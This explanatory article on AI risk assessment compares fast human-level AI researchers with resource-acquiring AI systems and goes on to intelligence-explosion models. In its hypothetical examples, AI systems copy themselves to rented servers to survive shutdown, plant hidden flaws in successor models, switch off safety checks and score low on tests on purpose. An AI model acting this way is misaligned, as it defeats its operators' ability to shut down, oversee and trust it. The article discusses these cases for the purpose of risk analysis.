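# How the risks of fast, human-level AI researchers differ from those of AI systems that can acquire resources

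## What are the two kinds of system, and why assess them separately?

Research on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) deals with both the ability to do research very quickly and the ability to obtain money, hardware and other means of acting in the world. A system could be strong in one and weak in the other.

Suppose a company runs a model in its own data centre and has it work on open problems in machine learning. The model reasons about as well as a skilled researcher and does a year of such a researcher's work in four weeks. The company pays for the electricity, decides how many processors the model may use, and can stop the program at any time. Now suppose a different model, which would make a mediocre researcher, takes small programming jobs over the internet, uses the fees to rent a server, and starts a copy of itself there. Its original operator can shut down the first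 copy, but the second keeps running for as long as the fees cover the rent.

The model in the data centre is a *fast human-level researcher*, an AI system that is about as able as a skilled human researcher but works much faster, using resources its operator provides. The model on the rented server is a *resource-acquiring system*, one that can obtain money, computing power, accounts or human help without its operator providing them. Each term describes a set of abilities, so one system may have both, and a model with only one may later gain the other through further training or better tools.

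Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, partly resembles the data-centre case. The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much the company's models speed up its research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the historical rate in one year, but that human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. In a response included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. By that account, the models were very useful to researchers but could not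 yet replace one.

### What counts as a resource

Computing power matters most directly, because a model cannot run without it. Money can buy computing power and other resources. To hold or spend money, a system usually needs an account with a bank, a payment service or a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers over the internet). These firms often check a customer's identity. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the evidence by more than 100 experts, listed passing such checks among the steps towards self-replication that models could not yet complete reliably.

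Credentials, meaning passwords and the digital keys that programs use to identify themselves to one another, can stand in for money. A stolen key to a cloud account, for example, gives access to machines that the victim pays for. Human labour is also a resource, whether the system hires people, persuades them or deceives them. People can in turn supply physical goods, such as processors or laboratory materials, that a program cannot move itself.

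A system can often use one resource to get another. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials. It can then allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges (the range of actions that other software allows it to take).

Under this definition, a system acquires a resource when it obtains something its operator did not provide. Spending a research budget from its operator does not count, however large the budget. A system that assigns itself a thousand extra processors in its operator's data centre without approval has acquired a resource, even though it never left that data centre. The means can be legal or illegal, since a system can pay for a server with freelance income or a stolen card number.

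### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that an intellect far beyond the human level might take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, describes a *speed superintelligence* as one that could do what a human does, but faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains (*Collective superintelligence*). A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (*Quality superintelligence*). The gap between people and other animals gives some idea of the quality form, since there are intellectual tasks that a chimpanzee will not complete however long it has.

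The fast human-level researcher resembles the speed form of superintelligence in its *serial speed*, which is how fast one running copy thinks and works. It also resembles the collective form when an operator runs *parallel copies*, which are instances of the same system working at the same time. Ten copies working at three times human pace would be a valuable research team, but they would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for superintelligence.

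Adding more minds has different effects from making one mind faster. *Superintelligence 5* notes that adding minds helps only where a task splits into parts that can be done at once, that the parts then have to communicate, and that no individual member becomes faster. In its example, a person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. The post grants that groups have an advantage in that their members often differ in knowledge and approach, but copies of one model may lack much of that advantage. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same base model may fail in correlated ways, so a thousand copies could share the same blind spot.

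For Bostrom, a system no cleverer than existing researchers is of special concern because of what it could build. His three forms of superintelligence suit different tasks, so their *direct reach* differs, but they have the same *indirect reach* because each could eventually build the others. A large enough group of fast, ordinary researchers might likewise design a system better than any of them. How likely that is depends on how much progress extra research effort produces, and on whether hardware or experiments slow the work.

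Bostrom's forms of superintelligence describe how a system thinks, and none of them involves acquiring resources. A system can be slow, work alone and be no smarter than a competent clerk, yet still rent a server. Resource acquisition is connected to these forms through hardware, because a system with money can buy machines to run more copies of itself and so grow from one weak worker into a collective.

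### What "human-level" leaves out

A skilled person's abilities tend to go together, so an employer who has seen a candidate write excellent software can safely assume that the candidate can count the chairs in a photograph. AI abilities come in less predictable combinations, which Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". In early 2026, leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. The particular gaps will change as models improve, but AI abilities could well remain uneven.

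A model that matches researchers on average may therefore not match any individual researcher's abilities. It might write code better than any of them but choose experiments worse than a first-year student, in which case a person has to choose the experiments and the work has to wait for that person. Uneven abilities also create dangers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a system that reasons and plans well but has a poor grasp of side effects and safety guidelines. Such a system can do harm by competently carrying out an unsafe plan. For instance, a research system like this might switch off a slow safety check to shorten an experiment.

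By contrast, a system may not need any outstanding ability to acquire resources. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them, and that a narrow ability can have significant effects through a powerful interface. It also cautions that a strong result on a reasoning task does not establish reliable planning or tool use. An evaluator who has only a model's science scores therefore knows little about whether the model could keep a small business solvent.

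### Weights, agents and internal deployment

A trained model is stored as a file of learned numbers, its *model weights*. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. A thief who copies the weights of a fast AI researcher obtains the researcher without paying to train it. If a system copies its own weights to machines it has rented, the operator still has the original file but has lost control of the copy.

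Weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and a running model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. An *agent* is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs, sending messages or making purchases. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) lists an agent's parts as the language model, its instructions, its tools and its memory. Bengio and colleagues stress that a person can review a text before acting on it, whereas an agent's mistake may do damage before anyone can intervene. A resource-acquiring system must be an agent. A fast AI researcher could in principle write proposals for staff to carry out, but that would make it much slower, so a developer has good reason to let it run experiments itself.

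*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any release. It is the natural setting for a fast researcher because the developer gains from the research whether or not it ever sells the model. The Indian Express reported that the models behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased; the company finished training three of them between July and October 2026. When a model is used only internally, outsiders depend on the developer for evidence. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, on the ground that the information could help other developers go faster. McCandlish defended the redactions but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. A system that opens accounts and rents servers, by contrast, has to deal with outside firms, which may notice what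 it is doing.

### Misalignment and misuse

Harm from either kind of system can start with the system or with a person. Bengio and colleagues call a system *misaligned* when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society more broadly. This can happen without anyone intending it. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making more of the answers correct. A model may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent passed it by and went to the old spot.

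*Misuse* is a person's deliberate use of AI to cause harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that the system may then be working exactly as its designers meant it to. The paper adds a category of systemic risks, such as a gradual concentration of power, which arise from AI's place in a society without any one actor intending them. Many documented risks don't fit cleanly into any of these categories.

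Both kinds of system could cause harm through misalignment or misuse. A misaligned fast researcher might plant a hidden flaw in the next model it helps to build, and a government might set an obedient one to work on weapons. A misaligned resource-acquiring system might pay for its own survival after its operator has tried to shut it down, and a criminal might direct an obedient one to run frauds and keep the proceeds. The damage could range from one victim's lost savings to a *catastrophic* outcome, which Grey and Segerie define as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible. They reserve *existential* for outcomes from which humanity could never recover its full potential.

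### Capability, propensity and opportunity

Showing that a model can do something dangerous is only one part of estimating a risk. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions necessary for a severe loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The systems must be able to cause such a loss (*capability*), they must tend to use their capabilities harmfully when they have the choice (*propensity*), and people must have deployed them in an environment where they have, or can gain, the chance to do so (*opportunity*).

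The literature often refers to opportunity as affordances, which *The Loss of Control Playbook* defines as the environmental resources and openings for affecting the world that are available to a system. A model may know how to write a persuasive email but be unable to send it because it isn't connected to a mail server. Bengio and colleagues consider the importance of what a system interacts with, the channels through which it can act, and the actions it is permitted to take. An agent with access to cloud infrastructure has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if both run on the same model.

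The three factors combine by multiplication. Let C mean that the system is able to cause a given harm, O that it has or gains the opportunity, and A that it then acts so as to cause the harm. The probability of the harm is

P(harm) = P(C) × P(O | C) × P(A | C and O)

where the bar means "given". With invented values of 0.5 for capability, 0.2 for opportunity and 0.1 for action, the result is 0.01, or one in a hundred. Someone who looked at capability alone would have put the figure fifty times too high. Someone who saw that the model had behaved well so far, and left out the chance that its next deployment would give it wider access, could err just as badly in the other direction. In cases of misuse the last term depends largely on people, since a person supplies the intention and the model need only comply.

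The two kinds of system differ in the middle term, opportunity. For a fast researcher that cannot obtain resources, opportunity depends mainly on the operator, who decides how many processors the model gets, whether it can alter the code that trains its successor, and who checks its results. An assessor can inspect these arrangements, and the operator can change them. A resource-acquiring system is good at obtaining more than the permissions it starts with, so its capability raises its opportunity. An estimate that treats the two as independent will be too low. *The Loss of Control Playbook* therefore asks assessors to allow for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting further access.

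Each kind of system therefore needs its own *threat model* and its own *risk profile*. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a specified harm. A test of research skill is relevant to only some of those steps. A risk profile covers the ways a system could cause harm, what each requires, what limits it, and how likely and severe it is.

Propensity is hard to determine for both kinds of system. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would restrict their deployment, so a low score may reflect a model's behaviour under test more than its ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. An operator who cannot rule these out can still limit what a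 system can access. This protects well against a model that depends on the operator for all its processors, but much less well against one that can find another supplier.

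## How much faster could human-level AI researchers work?

Calling an AI researcher fast can mean that each copy thinks quickly, that many copies work at once, or that research finishes sooner. These quantities can differ by orders of magnitude. A company could run a million copies, each writing thirty times faster than a person speaks, and still finish its next model only twice as soon if a training run that nobody could shorten took up half of the old schedule.

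### Serial speed

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. Suppose one copy of a model produces 100 tokens a second. That is about 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute, which is thirty times as fast as ordinary speech at 150 words a minute.

Comparing the copy's speed with human speech overstates its advantage, because people think faster than they talk. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, puts human thought at around 380 words a minute. The copy is only about twelve times faster than that.

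The number of words a model needs matters even more. Many models work through problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, including false starts. If a model needs ten times as many words as a person to reach the same answer, its speed advantage over speech falls from thirty times to three times, and its advantage over thought nearly disappears. It still gains some advantage from being able to work all 168 hours of the week, while a person typically works about 40.

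### The dispute over clock speed

Comparing transistors with neurons gives much larger figures, as in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, whereas even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If it takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike, a chip switching a billion times a second could do the work of a million spikes in sequence every second, so it could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

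The supplement presents this as a claim about what physics permits. The thousand operations cover the information that a spike passes on, but not the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that computation needed many more than a thousand steps in a row, but acknowledge that scientists have no agreed figure.

Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* argues that a tick of the clock does not correspond to any useful piece of thinking. Erdil's example is the A100, an older Nvidia processor whose clock ticks more than a billion times a second. The chip needs about 4.5 microseconds to do any matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, and about 100 microseconds to do one that makes good use of the hardware. A typical language model has around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that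 must happen in order. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, which allows 50 tokens a second. The chip can serve many other requests in that time, but each token in a request has to wait for the one before it.

Erdil also compares total computation. By a common estimate, the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, while a large language model of the time needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token. A brain's worth of computation could therefore produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concludes from this that the models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they were far better at doing many things at once.

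Several readers disagreed. One calculated that 50 tokens a second is about 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times what an average programmer writes, ignoring quality. Erdil replied that quality can't be ignored, because a model with fewer layers runs faster but gives worse answers. If quality didn't matter, a pocket calculator would count as thinking faster than GPT-4. Another reader suggested comparing times on the hardest tasks that both a person and a model can complete, and estimated that language models are 10 to 100 times faster on those. This is the most useful comparison for research, because a system's speed is irrelevant if it can't do the research.

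The transistor argument does show that present speeds are far below the physical limit. One reader imagined hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in the network, which might run a million times faster than a brain but would take roughly 300,000 times as much silicon. The reader doubted that anyone would build it, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more per dollar. For an AI researcher running on commercial processors, token rates are much better evidence of how fast it would work than clock speeds are.

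### How many copies could run

An operator that cannot make a copy of an AI researcher work faster can still run more copies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's processors could sustain a workforce equivalent to "at least millions" of top human researchers. The co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

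Chan and colleagues divide the tokens a developer can generate in a day by the tokens one researcher needs for a day's work. OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. They take a working day to require 500,000 tokens, the average that models generated in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. This gives 20 million researchers, or a range of 2 million to 200 million if the tokens per working day are ten times higher or lower.

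A "researcher equivalent" is an amount of work per day, so it combines the speed of each copy with the number of copies. If a day of a researcher's work takes 500,000 tokens, a copy producing 100 tokens a second around the clock does about 17 days of work per day (8.6 million tokens). Twenty million researcher equivalents would then be about 1.2 million copies running at that speed.

The 500,000-token figure is the weakest number in the calculation. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews by the research organisation Forethought, cites the same benchmark as evidence that AI systems had not surpassed human experts on eight-hour research tasks. A model that did match the experts might need many more tokens. Chan and colleagues explicitly assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. Their daily total also includes all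 of OpenAI's capacity for running models, and using all of it for research would leave none for customers.

Epoch AI, whose method they follow, estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how many tokens equal a day of human work. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so OpenAI's estimated 19 trillion tokens a day would match the thinking of 80 million people. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a job that takes a person an hour, which lowers the count to between 2.4 and 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain gives only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI applies its estimate only to tasks that models can already do.

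Tom Davidson made an older estimate in a 2023 talk at Anthropic. Once a developer has trained a model, it can use the same processors to run copies. Dividing the total number of operations in the training run by its length in seconds gives the number of operations those processors perform each second. Dividing that by the number of operations in one *forward pass* (a single run through the network, which produces one token) gives the number of passes per second. Davidson's toy example gave 40 million passes per second, or about 3.5 trillion tokens a day. At Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens a day per researcher, that is equivalent to about 7 million researchers.

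Davidson warned that the first systems able to do the research might need a thousand passes to match one second of human work. In that case, 40 million passes a second would equal 40,000 people thinking at any given moment. He still considered this a dramatic increase over the hundreds of people then advancing the leading models at AI companies.

All of these counts go out of date quickly. Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, in a September 2026 report summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page. Some of that fall comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't improve the processors a company already owns, but better software lets those processors run more copies.

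### From fast thinking to finished research

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 50 spent reading, thinking and writing code and 50 spent waiting for experiments. Researchers who think 50 times faster would finish the first part in one day. The experiments would still take 50 days, so the project would take 51 days, about half as long as before.

Computer scientists call this relationship *Amdahl's law*, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl:

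S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here S is the overall speed-up, f is the share of the original project time spent on tasks that get faster, and k is how many times faster those tasks become. With k = 50, S is about 2 when f is 0.5 and about 8.5 when f is 0.9. S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), however large k becomes.

| Share sped up (f) | k = 3 | k = 12 | k = 50 | k without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
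| 0.9 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 33.6 | 100 |

Once thinking is fast, making it faster achieves little. At f = 0.9, raising k from 50 to infinity raises S only from 8.5 to 10, while raising f to 0.99 with k at 50 roughly quadruples S. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in an economic model of AI research. Its "efficiency" is the output that a unit of computing power yields on tasks AI can do, and its "capability" is the share of tasks AI can do at all. A developer that halves the cost of running its AI gains efficiency, but people still have to do every task the AI could not do before.

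Amdahl's law treats the slow part of a project as fixed, but a sensible manager would move money and staff towards it. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the Northwestern University economist Jones (2025), allows for this. It models a laboratory with a fixed budget, whose rate of progress depends on the share of tasks machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Suppose machines take over half of the tasks from people and become infinitely productive at them. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the laboratory progresses twice as fast in the model, as under Amdahl's law. If plentiful work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage in others, the gain is larger. With a moderate setting of the bottleneck parameter (θ = −1), progress is four times as fast.

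Returns still diminish in this model. When machines account for 30% of research spending, a 1% improvement in the machines raises the rate of progress by 0.3%. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, their share of spending falls, so the next 1% improvement raises the rate of progress by less.

### Experiments, training runs and laboratories

When AI researchers have to wait, they are mostly waiting for computers. In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each person at their company, that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human, and that computing power for experiments kept growing at its recent rate. The company would have 900 times as much labour, but the researchers guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take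 to run, and one said that experiments were already waiting for processors.

Under Amdahl's law with k = 30, a twofold speed-up implies an f of about 0.52, and a twentyfold speed-up implies about 0.98. The five researchers therefore differed widely over how much of their work faster thinking could shorten. Forethought found them through its own contacts and considers them most representative of people who expect fairly quick progress.

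Faster thinking can also reduce the time spent waiting for experiments. Davidson points out that some experiments fail because of subtle bugs that researchers would have caught with more thought, and others keep running long after they have answered the question because nobody is watching them. According to one of Forethought's interviewees, coding time usually limits small experiments, so a company with very fast programmers could run far more of them. But small-scale results don't always hold at larger scales. Training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2, so researchers with only small models could have discarded a method that later became standard.

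Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. Davidson describes how shorter training runs become attractive when software improves very quickly. Suppose automated researchers have made training 10,000 times more efficient. A one-month run uses a third of the computation of a three-month run, so it would still provide about 3,300 times the old effective computation, and it would finish two months earlier. If efficiency had only doubled, the one-month run would produce a worse model than before. Some improvements do not require a new model. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, often takes less than 1% of the original training computation, and better instructions or tools may need no retraining.

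Laboratory sciences have fewer such shortcuts, because researchers have to wait for cells to grow and chemicals to react. One of Forethought's interviewees named robotics, protein folding and fusion reactor control as areas that depend on data from the physical world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI researchers could reuse existing data, and that people freed from other work could run many more experiments in parallel until robots took over. These measures would produce more results per month without shortening any single experiment. A system that made AI research ten times faster might therefore speed up drug development much less, since f is probably lower there.

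### Why many copies do not replace one fast worker

Extra copies help only where the work can be divided, and much research has to happen in sequence. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to help a factory produce robots at lower cost. However many engineers there are, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test an improvement, probably over several rounds that each build on the one before.

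Some computations also have to be done in order. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2026), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, identify problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and sequential decision-making whose dependent steps cannot be split efficiently among extra processors. A million copies of an AI researcher may explore a million possible proofs, but they would still have to work through a proof with a thousand dependent steps in order.

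Even when work can be divided among copies, they can waste effort by duplicating each other's plans, and their shared blind spots make this more likely. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a similar limit in the AI agents of March 2026, which seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of a professional's labour. Running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth, because the first run had already found the improvements within the agent's reach.

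Economists often represent these losses by raising the number of researchers to a power, λ. If λ is 1, fifty times as many researchers do fifty times as much work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses ¾, a value from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, fifty times as many researchers do about 19 times as much work. In the discussion under Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), one participant suggests that 0.4, which comes from work on software engineering, is about the lowest value in use. At 0.4, fifty times as many researchers do only about 5 times as much work.

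Some evidence suggests there is no penalty. Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubled the rate of progress. Computing power was also growing quickly in the years behind those estimates, so it may account for some of the progress that seems to come from extra researchers.

Trammell's more fundamental objection is to using any fixed exponent for a workforce in the millions. A fixed exponent implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast, which the robot factory example shows is implausible. He proposes instead that the tools for dividing and recombining work limit how many researchers can be useful at once. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise that limit, because engineers could test many changes in parallel. AI workers may start with a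 higher limit than people do, since new copies need no training and can share code and experiment logs directly. Raising it further would take more research, which would face the same constraints.

### A company with slower researchers

Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers as today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. This suggests that more or faster researchers could speed it up substantially.

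Greenblatt and Lifland develop the idea with three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI developer. SlowCorp's staff have a week to do their research. AutomatedCorp's staff have 50 years, to represent AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people and work for one calendar year. Each company gets the same total computing power, measured in H100s (widely used Nvidia AI processors).

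| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Ordinary mix at a leading AI company | World's best 100 |
| H100 processors | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's achievements. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so they expect at least another tenfold speed-up, with a best guess of about twentyfold. Readers who think SlowCorp would be much slower than NormalCorp, but doubt that AutomatedCorp would be much faster, need to explain why the two steps would have such different effects.

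Amdahl's law may explain why slowing researchers' thinking would affect progress more than speeding it up. If a project's time is split evenly between thinking and waiting, thinking ten times more slowly makes it take 5.5 times as long, while thinking ten times faster makes it go only 1.8 times as fast. Faster thinking can save at most the time originally spent thinking, but there is no limit to how much slower thinking can delay the project.

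Greenblatt and Lifland answer this kind of objection by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans. The aliens could have the same doubt about whether thinking at human speed would help them much, and they would be wrong. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that people should expect similar gains from thinking faster unless there is evidence that returns diminish at around human speed in particular. The share of time spent waiting is such evidence. On a project where humans spend half their time waiting, the aliens would spend only 2% of theirs waiting, so they would gain far more from faster thought than humans would.

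A commenter raised a different problem. SlowCorp has 625,000 processors for every researcher, and its week is too short for an ordinary training run. It would fail partly because its methods evolved for a company with far more staff per processor, and AutomatedCorp would have no matching advantage. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp that had always worked this way and had adapted to it, but the commenter found it very hard to guess how such a company would fare. Davidson had said in his talk that he knew of few cases where someone had measured how much faster a field moved when it suddenly gained an enormous amount of labour and its other inputs stayed the same.

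## Could fast AI researchers trigger an intelligence explosion?

Replacing a company's staff with fast AI researchers would raise its pace of work once, with the gain limited by experiments and duplicated effort. The pace could then keep rising, because AI research produces better AI, which the company can use to make the next improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, trace the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. They dispute that this is certain, because each round of improvement may achieve less than the one before if improvements become harder to find or research has to wait for something AI cannot supply.

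Chan and colleagues define an *intelligence explosion* as AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of progress happen in months or less. An intelligence explosion from software alone requires what Cunningham and colleagues call *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster without more human labour or computing power.

### How the loop works

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers AI systems that can do the work of any remote research employee at a leading AI company, and assumes the company's hardware stays constant. The AI researchers try to improve the software, meaning everything except the hardware, including the network design, the training method, the data and the tools around the finished model. When they find an improvement, the same processors can run more AI researchers or train better ones,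 which then join the search for the next improvement.

If a new method halves the computation each AI researcher needs, a data centre that ran a million copies can run two million. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use a software improvement almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

The AI never has to obtain anything for itself. The company supplies the processors, the electricity and permission to run the experiments. A system that could not rent a server or open a bank account could still take part in every round.

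### The simplest model

Let A be software efficiency, the amount of AI research work that a fixed set of processors can do, and let R be all the research effort so far. Measure both relative to their starting values. The simplest model has two equations:

A = R^r

dR/dt = kA

In the first equation, r is the *returns to research effort*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the effort quadruples efficiency. If r is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double efficiency. The second equation describes how efficiency affects the pace of research. Since the hardware is fixed, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, who add effort twice as fast. The constant k sets the starting pace.

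Combining the equations gives the growth rate of A:

g = (dA/dt)/A = r × k × A^(1 − 1/r)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI workforce supplies effort twice as fast, so the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(1 − 1/r). At r = 1, the next doubling takes twice the effort and has twice as many researchers working on it, so every doubling takes the same time. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the effort required, and slows down if r is below 1.

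| r | Effort for the next doubling, compared with the last | Growth rate after each doubling, compared with before | Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.44 times | 1.39 times | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 1.12 times | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 0.74 times | 27 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, so a modest error in r can change a forecast from two years to decades. Even if r is below 1, automation could greatly speed up research at first, but the pace would then decline unless the company added hardware or people.

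For any r above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the equations give infinite efficiency at a finite date, about 21 months after the start if r = 1.9. Real software cannot become infinitely efficient, and Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. It is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

### Estimates of r

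When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is roughly the first rate divided by the second. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

Forethought made this comparison using several measures of software progress. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent figure for language models was about 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a language model of a given ability halved every 3.6 months, but this figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought estimated that efficiency in both training and running models doubled about every 6 months. It concluded that software was probably improving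 faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which implies an r above 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers in each field to measure effort, and earlier estimates of software progress to measure output. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values at which the loop would fizzle out.

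Paper counts miss ideas that come from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe much to computer vision research. The output data are also limited to one average rate of progress per field, which the estimates assume was constant. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's spending on computing power, its staff numbers and the roughly threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency. This gives an r of about 0.96, just below the dividing line. However, it ignores the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

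Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. Their model includes the duplication exponent λ and β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Here r = λ/β, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). The averages across the three fields are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.31 and takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than today's pace after about 1.5 years.

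This calculation assumes that AI does all of the research, that r stays constant and that nothing else slows the work. It also uses a λ above 1. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either number alone. With the same ratio but a λ of 1, as in the simplest model, a tenfold acceleration would take longer, about 23 months, and with a λ of ¾ it would take about 30 months. The duplication penalty thus affects how fast an explosion unfolds, but not whether r is above or below the dividing line.

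The calculation is conservative in one respect. Its 4.5-month doubling time comes from research done mostly by people, so it leaves out any initial jump from adding millions of AI researchers.

### Will the next improvements be harder to find?

The estimates of r already include diminishing returns, but only at the rate seen in past research. AI researchers might exhaust their opportunities faster if they are good at only some kinds of improvement. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. The robot quickly clears the low branches, after which more robots of the same height add nothing. A taller robot, which represents a more capable model, can reach higher branches.

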